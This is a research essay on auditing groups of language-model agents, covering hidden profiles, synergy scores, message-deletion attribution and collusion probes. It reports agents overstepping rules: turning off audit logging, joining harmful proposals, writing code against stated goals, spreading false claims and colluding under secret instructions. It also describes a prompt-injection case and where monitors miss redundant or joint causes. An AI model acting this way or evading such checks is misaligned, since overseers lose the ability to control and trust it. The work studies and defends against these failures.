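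The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed to harmful proposals without considering the ethics of the proposal as a whole. Other agents objected, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mainly from those that had not objected.

One run of the news task shows how a constraint can disappear. One agent on the team wrote documentation that listed minimising misinformation as a goal, but another wrote ranking code that added 0.7 times an article's misinformation score to its priority, so the most dubious articles came first. That formula would make sense in a tool that sends suspect articles to fact-checkers. Of the team's top 50 recommendations, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for the single agent in the paired run. Both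 exceeded the 5% limit in the task description, but only the team wrote code that worked against its own stated goal.

An auditor who checked the agent that wrote the documentation would find nothing wrong. The programmer could easily pass too if its ticket omitted the constraint, because the auditor would be checking the code against that ticket. Reading the documentation and the code together exposes the contradiction. The team's review step could have caught it, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own.

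The size of the effect depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed as large as before in the news task. An auditor who knew only that single Opus 4.5 agents behaved better could not have predicted which gaps would close. Sonnet 4 teams also scored much lower than single agents. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both settings, and GPT-5-mini teams often failed to send correctly formatted emails. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that the gap exists in some realistic settings. Their explanation comes from reading transcripts, and they could test it by copying the full set of constraints into every sub-task and seeing whether the gap closes.

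### Facts that a group has but does not use

A team can fail in a similar way when the missing item is a fact instead of a constraint, as in the hidden profiles that psychologists study. Suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers. The first supplier has three advantages, and all four agents know them. The second has four advantages, and each agent knows a different one. If the advantages count equally, the group has distributed knowledge that the second supplier is better, but each agent initially has good reason to vote for the first, because it knows three advantages of the first and only one of the second.

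Human groups often fail at such tasks. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* cites a review of 65 studies, in which groups talked much more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew. They were far less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the complete information.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on hidden profiles, in which they discussed a choice, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, the most successful model, and only 17 to 36% of the time with the others. Most groups therefore did worse than the 50% expected by chance, as one would expect if the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could reason from the evidence, but most groups failed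 to bring it together and act on it.

The group could fail because an agent never mentions its private fact, or because the others give that fact too little weight against an apparent consensus. Anthropic's percentages don't separate these two failures. An auditor could tell them apart by searching the discussion for each private fact and checking whether any agent changed its mind after reading it.

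If the facts never come up, a rule that makes agents share them may help. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which agents received cards that each ruled out some of twelve possible answers. They had to copy their cards into a common table, and a program checked the copies before another agent gave the final answer. The answer was correct in 26% of trials when three agents held two cards each, 96% when they held four each, and 100% when four agents covered all 16 cards. Because sharing was compulsory, the experiment shows the value of complete evidence but not whether agents would volunteer it in a free discussion.

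Hidden profiles can also mislead a joint audit, because an auditor who pools four agents' records can work out something that the group never did. If the group chose the worse supplier, the pooled records prove that the evidence for the better one was available, but not that the group reached that conclusion and ignored it. The same applies if the pooled facts would have revealed a fraud or a safety problem. Before saying that the group knew, the auditor has to find a message or an action that depended on the combined facts.

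## Measuring joint information in a group's behaviour

An auditor can still look for the effect of the combined facts without knowing those facts or the rule that joins them. If a group's next move depends on a combination of its agents' states, the auditor should be able to predict that move better from all the agents together than from each one alone. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, turned this idea into a score and tried it on simulated bird flocks and recordings from a monkey's brain. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied it to language-model agents.

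### A parity that persists

Suppose two agents each hold a bit, and in every round both see the same fair coin toss. On heads both flip their bits, and on tails both keep them. Each agent's next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever its current bit. But the parity of the two bits (their XOR) never changes, because flipping both bits leaves it the same.

To score such a group, the auditor picks a quantity V that describes the whole group, here the parity, and calculates

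S = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V later),

where Xₖ is the state of agent k. If the starting bits are random, the present parity gives 1 bit about the later parity and neither agent's bit gives any, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. Rosas and colleagues call such a feature "a sort of statistical ghost", since it persists although no single agent influences it.

The figure of 1 bit is an average over many runs with random starts. The parity never changes within a run, so an auditor with a single record has no uncertainty about it to reduce and calculates an S of 0. In the original version of the example, the parity stays the same from one round to the next only with a certain probability. If that probability is 0.9, the parity changes about once every ten rounds in a single long record, and S is 0.53 bits.

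Riedl uses two further scores. The first, pairwise synergy, is the synergistic information that two agents' present states give about their joint next state. Riedl takes the median over all pairs in a group. This score doesn't require a choice of V. The second, the triplet gain, is G₃ = I₃ − I₂, where I₃ is the information that three agents together give about the later V, and I₂ is the information from the most informative pair among them.

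For the two agents with the common coin, pairwise synergy is 1 bit. The table gives all three scores for groups of three. In the first row, a random draw each round selects either no agents or two agents to flip their bits, so the parity of the three bits stays the same. In the second, all three agents hold the same bit, which never changes, and V is that bit. In the third, each agent holds one bit of each kind, and V consists of the shared bit and the parity.

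| What the three agents hold | Pairwise synergy | S | Triplet gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits with a lasting parity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One constant bit, the same for all | 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 |

Pairwise synergy is zero in the first row because no two agents together hold any information about the parity of all three. In the last row, S is negative because the formula subtracts the shared bit three times, even though the parity is as synergistic as before. Redundancy can hide synergy in this way, so Rosas and colleagues treat a positive S as sufficient evidence of synergy and a negative S as inconclusive.

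*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the repeated subtraction. Its simplest correction adds back n − 1 times the information that all n parts share. This raises the last row from −1 to 1 and the constant bit from −2 to 0, the correct values. For ten fish swimming in a school, with the school's centre as V, the correction raised the average score from −0.01 to 0.98. For a simulated flock that circled rigidly, it raised the score from −1.39 to 0.66.

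But the correction needs a measure of redundancy, and Sas and colleagues use the minimum-mutual-information rule, which wrongly finds redundancy between independent bits when the target is a copy of them. If two agents each keep an independent bit and V is the pair of bits, the correction raises the score from the correct value of 0 to 1 bit. With ten fish, the correction multiplies any such error by nine.

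### Ten agents and a hidden sum

Riedl gave groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents a guessing game that Goldstone and colleagues had developed for people. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and do not know the size of the group. They learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

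On a web page summarising the study, Riedl (2026) explains why this is hard. Suppose the target is 55. If every agent guesses 5, the sum is 50, and if every agent guesses 6, it is 60. Agents that all respond alike will swing between these two sums. To reach 55, some agents have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the Plain condition received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the Persona condition, each agent also received a name, an occupation and a personality. The theory-of-mind condition added an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Its prompt also included an instruction to adjust guesses "to complement the group", so any division of roles there was not wholly spontaneous.

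For the analysis, Riedl subtracted a tenth of the target from each guess and used the group's total error as V. He then sorted the values into two bins, high and low, and tested how well the values in one round predicted those in the next.

### Shuffled controls

Short records can make unrelated things look related. If an observer sees two independent coins tossed twice each, there is a one in four chance that both coins land differently the second time. The observer would then calculate 1 bit of mutual information between them, although the true value is zero.

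In the guessing game, a standard approximation suggests that with 20 observations this bias adds about 0.04 bits to the mutual information between two variables that can each be high or low. S contains one such term with a plus sign and ten with a minus sign, so it comes out about a third of a bit too low. For pairwise synergy, the two sources together have four possible values, and so does the target. With 20 observations, the total information therefore comes out about a third of a bit too high, and some of this excess can be mistaken for synergy.

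Riedl therefore compared each group with shuffled copies of its own record. One method cuts the record into blocks of two rounds and puts the blocks in random order, keeping the ten agents' guesses from each round together. This destroys any sequence longer than two rounds but leaves the bias roughly unchanged. The p-value is the share of copies that score at least as high as the real record. Subtracting the copies' median score from the real score gives a bias-corrected score. Another method shuffles each round's guesses among the agents. This keeps each round's sum the same but removes any lasting roles, so comparing the real record with these copies tests whether it matters which agent does what.

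### What the groups showed

Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the scores did:

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected S above zero | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Corrected I₃ above zero | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Triplet gain | Slightly positive (p = 0.026) | Near zero | Near zero |

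The p-values come from a test of whether the scores of a condition's 200 groups tend to lie above zero. The evidence for a positive S is strongest in the Plain condition, where the prompt did least to encourage coordination. But the order of the conditions depends on the length of the records. When Riedl used only the first ten rounds, S was significant only in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 0.028).

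The theory-of-mind prompt clearly raised I₃, so three agents' guesses together gave more information about the group's next error. Since the triplet gain was near zero, the best pair gave about as much information as all three. Riedl attributes this to the agents aligning themselves with the common feedback, which is closer to the constant bit than to the parity. The result does not rule out information that is available only from larger combinations of agents, because a parity across all ten would also give every triplet a gain of zero.

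The web page claims "strong, sustained emergence capacity" for the theory-of-mind condition. Emergence capacity is Riedl's name for pairwise synergy. The paper is more cautious, reporting significant pairwise synergy in only 18% of these groups and corrected scores that were not clearly above zero (p = 0.099).

Riedl measured pairwise synergy with Williams and Beer's original method and repeated the analysis with the minimum rule. Both methods count independent bits as partly synergistic, so an agent with a steady habit could raise the score without any interaction. Shuffling the rounds does not rule this out, because it breaks up the agents' separate habits along with any coordination. The Persona condition, which gave agents stable characters but did not ask them to consider one another, had the highest share of groups with significant scores.

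The feedback could also produce synergy. A program adds up the ten agents' guesses and all ten react to the result, so the next error depends on the combination even if no agent thinks about the others. To control for this, Riedl simulated agents that search by halving the range and analysed only how the real groups differed from them. S was still higher than in the shuffled copies. For pairwise synergy, Riedl reports this check with three bins instead of two, and only the theory-of-mind condition passed (p = 0.025, against 0.999 for Plain and 0.896 for Persona). When Riedl instead removed a linear trend, again using three bins, Plain and Persona passed and the theory-of-mind condition did not (p = 0.991). Riedl considers the simulated baseline the stricter test and attributes the other result to sparse data. Because the conditions that pass depend on the choice of baseline, these results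 are weak evidence of pairwise synergy in any one condition.

The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted which groups would succeed (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), though neither did alone. Each unit of redundancy raised the odds ratio for a unit of synergy by about 27% (e^0.24 ≈ 1.27), and vice versa. Groups that succeed stop playing and leave shorter records, so Riedl measured both quantities over the first ten rounds only and adjusted for the 23% of groups that had finished by then. The association fits the view that a group needs both a common aim and different contributions. The evidence that the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by raising synergy is weaker (p = 0.053).

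Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition:

| Model | Success, lowest to highest condition | Pooled p-value for S |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5–14% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53–61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60–75% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 | 51–71% | 0.00024 |

The pooled test of pairwise synergy was highly significant for all four models, including Llama 8B, which rarely solved the task. The results for S were mixed. Gemini groups were the most successful but did not pass the pooled test for S, although their corrected scores were above zero in two of the three conditions. Qwen3 agents often got stuck in their own reasoning when the feedback seemed contradictory, so Riedl added an instruction to repeat the last guess.

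### Few significant groups, one very significant result

About 3.5% of the 600 GPT-4.1 groups (21 groups) had a p-value for S below 0.05, fewer than the 30 or so expected by chance. Yet when Riedl pooled all 600 p-values, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Ronald Fisher's pooling method adds up −2 ln p over all groups. If there is no effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each contributes 2 on average, so the expected total for 600 groups is 1,200, with a standard deviation of 49. A pooled p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ requires a total of about 1,650.

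Suppose every group had a p-value of 0.2. No group would be significant on its own, but each would contribute 3.2 to the total, which would be 1,931. Many slightly low p-values can therefore add up to overwhelming evidence. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time is hard to distinguish from a fair one after 20 tosses but easy to distinguish after 10,000.

Something like this probably happened here. With 200 shuffled copies, the smallest possible p-value should be 1/201, which adds 10.6 points to the pooled total. The 21 significant groups could then supply at most 223 of the 1,650 points. The other 579 groups would have to average about 2.5 points each, compared with 1.7 by chance. Riedl does not report how the individual p-values were distributed, so this remains an inference. Also, if the program recorded a p-value of 0 whenever no copy scored higher than the real record, a single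 such group would make the pooled total infinite.

Short records help explain why so few groups had significant scores. A group that solves the task in six rounds leaves three blocks, which can be arranged in only six orders. One of these is the original order, so about a sixth of the shuffled copies will match the real score exactly, and the p-value cannot fall much below 0.17 however well the group coordinated.

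About 3.3% of the Llama 8B groups had a p-value below 0.05, nearly the same share as for GPT-4.1, but their pooled p-value was 1, so most must have scored lower than their shuffled copies. This would fit groups whose agents all move up and down together, because S then subtracts the same information ten times.

The pooled result is of little use to an auditor with one deployment. It is evidence that GPT-4.1 groups in this game tend to have a positive S, but it does not identify which groups do. An auditor who flagged every group with a p-value below 0.05 would have flagged fewer groups than chance predicts, so a flag would be almost no evidence of a positive S, and the lack of one would not rule it out. Pairwise synergy was significant in about 32% of groups, well above chance, but that score may reflect the agents' separate habits.

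The auditor could collect more evidence by running many copies of the deployment from different starting states and pooling the results. Cutting one long log into pieces is a poor substitute because Fisher's method assumes independent p-values, and neighbouring pieces of a log share the same agents, memories and tasks.

### Choosing what to measure

The scores also depend on V. In the example of two agents with a common coin, S would be 0.07 bits instead of 1 if the auditor chose "both bits are 1" as V instead of the parity. Riedl and Rosas recommend repeating an analysis with other targets, time lags and redundancy measures. For the guessing game, Riedl also tried setting V to the weighted combination of guesses that varied most. These checks are sensible, but an auditor who tries enough versions of V will eventually find a positive score by luck. It is safer to choose V before looking at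 the data, using a quantity that the rule under audit covers, such as total spending.

Binning can also create a positive S. For example, a single agent might name numbers from 1 to 4 at random but always stay odd or always stay even. If V is "odd or even" and the record shows only whether each number was low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), V predicts itself perfectly but the record gives no information about it. S is then 1 bit, even though the group has only one agent. Riedl and Rosas warn that a positive score may reflect only V when the subtracted terms are close to zero. Those terms are also zero in the lasting parity example, but the synergy is real in that case because the records are complete.

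Under their reporting rules, analysts should also test the software on small systems with known answers, including one in which all the information is unique. That test would expose the error that occurs with two independent bits. Analysts should also use a second redundancy measure from a different family, so that the two can give different results. Riedl's two measures do not meet this standard because both make the same mistake.

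Riedl and Rosas want the decomposition to clarify what simpler measures capture, not to replace them. This is their answer to the objection that ordinary mutual information would be enough and needs less data. Mutual information by itself, they argue, does not distinguish synergy from redundancy. The guessing game supports their argument, because I₃ alone would suggest that the theory-of-mind groups held the most joint information. Only the triplet gain shows that a pair of agents usually held as much information as three.

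### Synergy without a secret

In the guessing game, the synergistic information concerned whether the next sum would be too high or too low. The agents weren't hiding this information, and they explained their choices openly. One in the theory-of-mind condition wrote that if others picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely." An auditor reading that transcript would learn the agent's strategy but not the group's next error. Riedl's tests used only the guesses, so they are no evidence of a plan or message stored across the agents.

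Measurements of joint information are also not direct evidence of how the agents coordinated. Riedl and Rosas point out that a pattern involving many parts does not prove a mechanism that involves them all, and that an analyst has to intervene in the system to find out whether such a mechanism exists. Riedl's random assignment of prompts is an intervention of this kind, and it shows that the prompt changed the groups' behaviour, but not which agents' choices depended on which other agents.

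Hidden content can also exist without any measurable synergy over time. If two agents store the two random numbers that open a safe and never change or use them, nothing in the record varies, and all three scores are zero. An auditor would have to observe the two numbers jointly affecting something. Rosas and colleagues give a minimal example of a joint effect, in which the parity of all the agents' bits determines the first agent's next bit, while the other agents' next bits are random. All the present bits together predict the first agent's next bit exactly, though no single agent's bit helps to predict it. If that next bit decides whether the first agent places an order, the auditor has an action to trace back to the agents' combined bits.

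## Tracing an action to a combination of messages

An auditor who already knows which action went wrong can start the search for joint information from that action. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) proposes a method for this called Collective Dependence Analysis. It takes one decision by one agent, deletes messages from what the agent had read, and measures how the chance of the action changes.

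### Support, necessity and sufficiency

Suppose a purchasing agent needs goods for 3,200 euros. It can ask for the manager's signature, or avoid the signature by splitting the order. Before deciding, it reads a set M of messages from the other buyers. The support h(S) for splitting is the log-odds of that action against a named alternative when the agent sees only the messages in S and its usual instructions:

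h(S) = log₂(probability of splitting / probability of asking)

If splitting is eight times as likely as asking, the support is 3 bits. The method replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 4 with 4, so even odds or lower count as no support, and odds of 16 to 1 or higher count as full support.

Each message i then gets two scores. Its necessity is h(M) − h(M without i), the support lost when only that message is deleted. Its sufficiency is h(i alone) − h(no messages), the support gained when the agent reads only that message.

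The table gives invented values for three messages in four situations. In the "single" column, message A claims that management has dropped the signature rule, while B and C are about deliveries. In the "redundant" column, A and B both make that claim. In the "joint" column, A says that the signature check applies to each invoice separately, and B says that Lindner will send two invoices on request, so the agent needs both messages to see that splitting would work. The "mixed" column keeps these two messages and adds a message C that can take the place of B, because it says that Lindner's web shop accepts two orders a day.

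| Messages the agent sees | Single | Joint | Redundant | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All three | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *Necessity of A, B, C* | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| *Sufficiency of A, B, C* | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
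| *Smallest removal that works* | A | A or B | A and B | A |

A joint message is necessary for the action but not sufficient, while a redundant message is sufficient but can be removed without changing the action. In the mixed column, B and C have zero on both scores, as does the delivery news in the other columns, but the agent would not split the order if B and C were both missing. Individual scores are therefore not enough, and the method has to test combinations of messages.

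### From single messages to combinations

Two searches for useful combinations use the same threshold, 70% of the support that the messages add. In the example, the messages add 4 bits, so a removal must take away at least 2.8 bits, and a retained set must restore at least 2.8.

The removal search starts with every message deleted and tries restoring them one at a time, from the highest individual score to the lowest. It restores a message only if support stays low. In the mixed case, it tries A first and restores it, because A alone gives no support. Adding B would then raise support to 4, so B stays deleted, and C stays deleted for the same reason. The search returns {B, C}. Deleting these two messages keeps support low, but the set is larger than necessary.

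The restoration search also begins with no messages, but it adds them until support returns and then drops any that aren't needed. Here it adds A and B and stops.

Neither search has found that deleting A alone would be enough. The method therefore shortlists at most eight messages, drawn from the search results and the highest individual scores, and tests every subset, at most 2⁸ = 256. Deleting any message shifts the scores slightly, so a message that qualifies only because it is necessary must meet one of two conditions. Either deleting it lowers support more than deleting an unrelated message usually does in harmless conversations, or it belongs to the set that the restoration search found. In the mixed case, the full test finds two minimal sufficient sets, {A, B} and {A, C}, and two minimal removals, {A} and {B, C}. The method then names all three messages as the explanation and recommends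 deleting A.

Testing every subset of a 50-message conversation would take about 10¹⁵ evaluations. Chidichimo's method needed 206 on average, but it doesn't test combinations outside the shortlist. A complete test was feasible for 225 ten-message conversations. The recommended removal was the smallest possible in all but one, but in 52% of the conversations the explanation missed other minimal removals.

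The last step is a replay, in which the auditor reruns the decision many times with the selected messages deleted and counts how often the agent still takes the action. The searches use only scores, so only the replay directly tests whether removing the messages changes the agent's behaviour.

### What deleting one message at a time misses

Many methods delete one message at a time instead of testing combinations. This fails in the redundant column, where every message's necessity is zero. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads two texts giving the same release date for a television series. One is a real announcement, and the other is an attacker's instruction to output that date. Deleting either text changes little, because the other still leads the model to give the same date.

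*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a score measures only what a passage adds to the rest of the text, two exact duplicates both get zero. The paper presents this as an advantage, since repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important. But an auditor using such a score to stop an action would miss both copies of the instruction that caused it.

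The problem also shows up in measurements. *Cited but Unused* (2026) used deletion to test whether a model's claims came from particular sources. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 with six models. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) defines dependence between an agent's steps by a similar deletion test and has to assume that the record contains no redundant interactions. *DCFA* (2026), a method for explaining failures in groups of agents, links an earlier step to a later one only if the earlier step is necessary and sufficient for the later one. Applied strictly to the invented scores, that rule would yield a cause only in the "single" column.

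The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, does take combinations into account. It is the average amount that a message adds to the support over all the orders in which the messages could arrive. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, used it on a simulated failure that occurred only if two steps both went wrong. The steps received almost equal shares of the responsibility, 0.44 and 0.45. But an auditor can't tell from equal shares what to delete. In the invented example, A and B each get 2 bits in both the joint and the redundant columns, although deleting one message is enough in the joint case and useless in the redundant one.

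### Tests with planted messages

Chidichimo generated 2,520 conversations of 10, 30 or 50 messages and planted messages in them that supported a forbidden action, such as switching off audit logging. The deciding agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. 1,670 conversations qualified for the main comparison because the model favoured the forbidden action and the messages had increased its support.

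| Messages deleted | Violations in replay |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Selection by Collective Dependence Analysis | 6% |
| The single most necessary message | 45% |
| The same number of messages, chosen at random | 88% |
| The same number, with the highest individual scores | 13% |
| Those with the highest Shapley values, at the same computing budget | 21% |

The 45% average covers very different cases. When two planted messages were redundant, deleting the most necessary one left a violation rate of 81%, while deleting the method's selection left 7%. With three redundant messages, the rates were 99% and 10%. Ranking messages by individual scores did fairly well here, but only because the full method supplied the right number of messages to delete.

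The explanations were less reliable than the removals. For joint pairs, the method named exactly the planted messages in 77% of the qualifying conversations on the two tasks used to set its thresholds, and in 62% on two new tasks. For joint triples, it did so in 68% on the first two tasks and in none of the four qualifying conversations on the new ones. Deleting one message in a joint group is enough to stop the action, so a removal can work even if the explanation is incomplete, but an auditor relying on that explanation would miss some of the agents that contributed.

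There were only four such conversations because 83% of all joint triples did not qualify for analysis. In replays of all 360 conversations with joint triples, the agent broke the rule only 12% of the time with every message in place, compared with 99 to 100% when the messages were redundant. Llama usually failed to act when it had to connect three facts.

The method also worked less well on long conversations. Removing the selected messages cut violations from 47% to 3% in conversations of 100 messages, but only to 21% in conversations of 200, partly because the method overlooked copies of redundant messages. In a small trial with nine conversations of 500 messages, violations fell from 33% to 18%, and analysing one decision took about 43 minutes on a high-end processor. The copy of the message board from the Hugging Face attack contains about 63,000 messages. An auditor would first have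 to work out which of them a given agent had read, and even those could be too many for this method.

### Violations that the agents produced themselves

Chidichimo also let Llama agents write their own messages. In one task, the agents exchanged maintenance and test reports and then configured software under a rule that audit logging must stay on. They switched logging off in 503 of 2,400 decisions, most often when they had an incentive to do so. In a second task, agents had to wait for identity checks before approving requests, and they never broke this rule in 1,800 decisions.

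Of the 503 violations, 485 qualified for analysis. Deleting the selected messages, 2.7 on average, reduced the violation rate in replay from 98% to 9%. Correct decisions about whether to deploy the software rose from 20% to 79%, so violations did not fall merely because the agent stopped acting. Deleting the same number of messages with the highest individual scores reduced the violation rate only to 49%. Testing combinations therefore made a much bigger difference here than with planted messages.

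The method labelled 61% of these violations redundant, 17% mixed, 17% single and 5% joint. Deleting the most necessary message still left a violation in 93% of the redundant cases.

A redundant label does not prove that several agents contributed, since one agent may have repeated itself. In 26% of the cases, the explanation included only the deciding agent's own earlier messages. Chidichimo then checked which messages those earlier ones had drawn on, which raised the share of violations linked to another agent from 74% to 95%. This step relied on scores without a replay, so it shows where the earlier messages probably got their content but not that the other agents caused the violation.

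GPT-6 Astra was given the same conversations and told which action to explain. When asked for all the supporting messages, it also brought violations down to 9%, but it deleted 5.4 messages on average, twice as many as the more elaborate method. Deployment decisions were correct 89% of the time after its deletions, more often than after the other method's. When asked for the smallest set of messages to remove, it deleted 2.8 on average and left violations at 16%. In the planted conversations, it named exactly the right messages in 2,516 of 2,520 cases. The case for the more elaborate method is therefore that it deletes fewer messages and reports how the messages depend on one another, since it does not stop more violations.

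These findings come from a single author who works for, and holds equity in, the company that funded the study. People have not yet checked the explanations. Three frontier models judged 94% of a sample at least partly plausible, but only 54% fully plausible.

### How rare is joint support?

Joint support matters most for group-level state because it is the closest counterpart to synergy here. Chidichimo applied the method in three other settings. In two, hostile agents tried to mislead others by spreading false claims about a colleague's travel plans or steering them towards worse tasks. The third was Among Us, a game in which crewmates try to identify and vote out hidden impostors.

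| Setting | Qualifying cases | Single | Redundant | Mixed | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software configuration | 485 | 83 | 296 | 82 | 24 |
| False travel claims | 220 | 4 | 188 | 28 | 0 |
| Steering towards worse tasks | 320 | 12 | 244 | 54 | 10 |
| Wrong votes in Among Us | 130 | 27 | 31 | 38 | 34 |

The method probably didn't miss enough joint cases to explain the low figure of 5% in the software task. In the planted conversations, it recognised about four-fifths of the qualifying joint pairs, and correcting for that would raise 5% to about 6%. Only 18 violations in the software task failed to qualify, and if all of them were joint, the share would be about 8%.

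Most of the excluded joint triples, however, never led to a violation, so the method had nothing to explain. This suggests that joint support is rare among violations because Llama seldom acts on it, even when it has all the facts. In a real group, the facts must also reach the agent that decides. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for one agent with all the facts. The agents could combine facts that had been mentioned, but they often failed to mention them.

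Both obstacles depend on the model, and newer models may overcome them. Groups running on Mythos 5 solved most of Anthropic's hidden profiles, and GPT-6 Astra easily connected the planted facts in Chidichimo's conversations, although it was given the action to explain. Agents running on such models might act on joint support far more often than the Llama agents did, or they might recognise the violation and refuse. No experiment has yet tested which they would do. The low share of joint cases comes from groups of Llama agents in one task, so it is weak evidence about what stronger agents would do.

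The high share of redundant cases also depends partly on the settings. The agents spreading false travel claims repeated them, which makes redundancy likely. However, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, they studied thousands of agents that shared answers on a public wiki in June 2026. Simple models in which each agent copies whatever it happens to see reproduced most of the group's structure. Copying produces repeated messages, but De Marzo and colleagues did not test whether any agent's action depended on them.

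Among Us is the exception, with 26% joint cases, but those labels are unstable. When Chidichimo repeated the analysis on 40 wrong votes, only about half of the cases that qualified both times kept the same label.

### When the auditor cannot read the scores

These labels were unstable because the game required a different way of estimating support. In the software task, Chidichimo read the probabilities that Llama assigned to the possible next words just before it committed to a decision. In Among Us, the agents reasoned before each vote, so Chidichimo ran every version of the decision ten times and counted the votes. With so few samples, chance can change which messages the method selects. Repeated analyses selected exactly the same messages for removal in only 41 to 63% of cases.

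Many deployments use hosted models that return only text. An auditor can then have another model read the messages and supply the scores. Chidichimo tested this on the planted conversations by having Qwen 2.5 32B choose which messages to delete from the Llama agent's input. Across 607 conversations, the violation rate was 10% with Qwen's choices and 9% with Llama's own. But the two models chose the same removal in only 66% of conversations and gave the same explanation in 61%. A substitute can therefore find a removal that works but explain the agent's action differently, because its scores describe what would have led the substitute to act.

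For the false travel claims, the agents ran on hosted models, and Llama supplied the scores as a substitute. Deleting the messages selected with these scores reduced false answers from 58% to 2%, while deleting only the most necessary message reduced them to 50%. However, this was an easy test of a substitute, because the selections contained about half of each conversation and ranking messages by sufficiency alone did nearly as well, reducing false answers to 4%.

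When the scores come from a different model, it is essential to replay the decision on the original one. But Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers to the same input even on their most predictable setting, so an auditor has to compare rates over many runs. The provider may also have changed the model since the original run. Seven of the agents with false beliefs ran on GPT-5.4 mini, and none of them repeated the belief in replay even with every message in place, so their replays could not show whether removing messages eliminated the belief.

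If rerunning is impossible, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how to estimate each agent's contribution from one recorded run by tracing which statements support which others. In a test with three agents, the method's ranking agreed well with a full Shapley calculation. The paper also reports cases in which an agent's contribution to the content differed from the damage caused by disturbing that agent, so tracing support does not always show what would have stopped the action.

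### The auditor has to name the action

Deleting the items that Collective Dependence Analysis selects can disrupt correct decisions as well as wrong ones. In Among Us, it reduced repeats of a wrong vote from 89% to 39%, but 63% of the new votes still went to an innocent crewmate. When Chidichimo applied the method to 266 correct votes against impostors, repeats fell from 92% to 54%, and a quarter of the new votes went to crewmates. An operator who used the method to delete messages automatically could therefore disrupt sound decisions, so someone has to decide that an action is wrong before the method is used to delete anything.

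The scores are a poor guide to that. Chidichimo compared the harmful conversations with decoys in which the facts did not connect, for example because the messages about logs and those about maintenance concerned different systems. On the scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1, the agent's own probability of acting scored 0.73 at telling the two apart, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0.93 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.98. An alarm based on the method predicted 81% of the violations in the agents' own conversations with few false alarms, but only because the operator had told it which action to watch for.

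An auditor cannot use this method to discover what a group is planning, or to find state outside the messages the method is allowed to delete. If the cause is in the agent's weights or fixed instructions, support stays high whichever messages the auditor deletes. The four buyers who together spent 12,000 euros had exchanged no messages, so the auditor would have nothing to delete. A wipe-and-keep test of memories and files can cover some of what this method misses, but the auditor must still know which behaviour to count.

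## Combining readings of several agents' internal activations

An auditor can use Collective Dependence Analysis only after identifying an action as wrong. To use an activation probe, the auditor instead records the activations of some agents that collude and some that do not, trains a small classifier on these labelled examples, and applies it to agents whose conduct is unknown. Because the classifier uses activations, it might detect collusion that the agents never mention in their messages.

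### From activations to a score

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to collude. They recorded each agent's middle-layer activations at the end of its public messages. In Qwen3-32B, one of the models they used, the activations at each layer are a list of 5,120 numbers. They rescaled each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training examples. A logistic regression then gave each number a weight, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for colluders and low for honest agents.

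The list of weights, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction d, and an agent with activations z gets the score s = z · d. For example, if each list has only three numbers and d is (0.6, 0, 0.8), an agent with activations (2, −1, 0.5) scores 0.6 · 2 + 0 · (−1) + 0.8 · 0.5 = 1.6.

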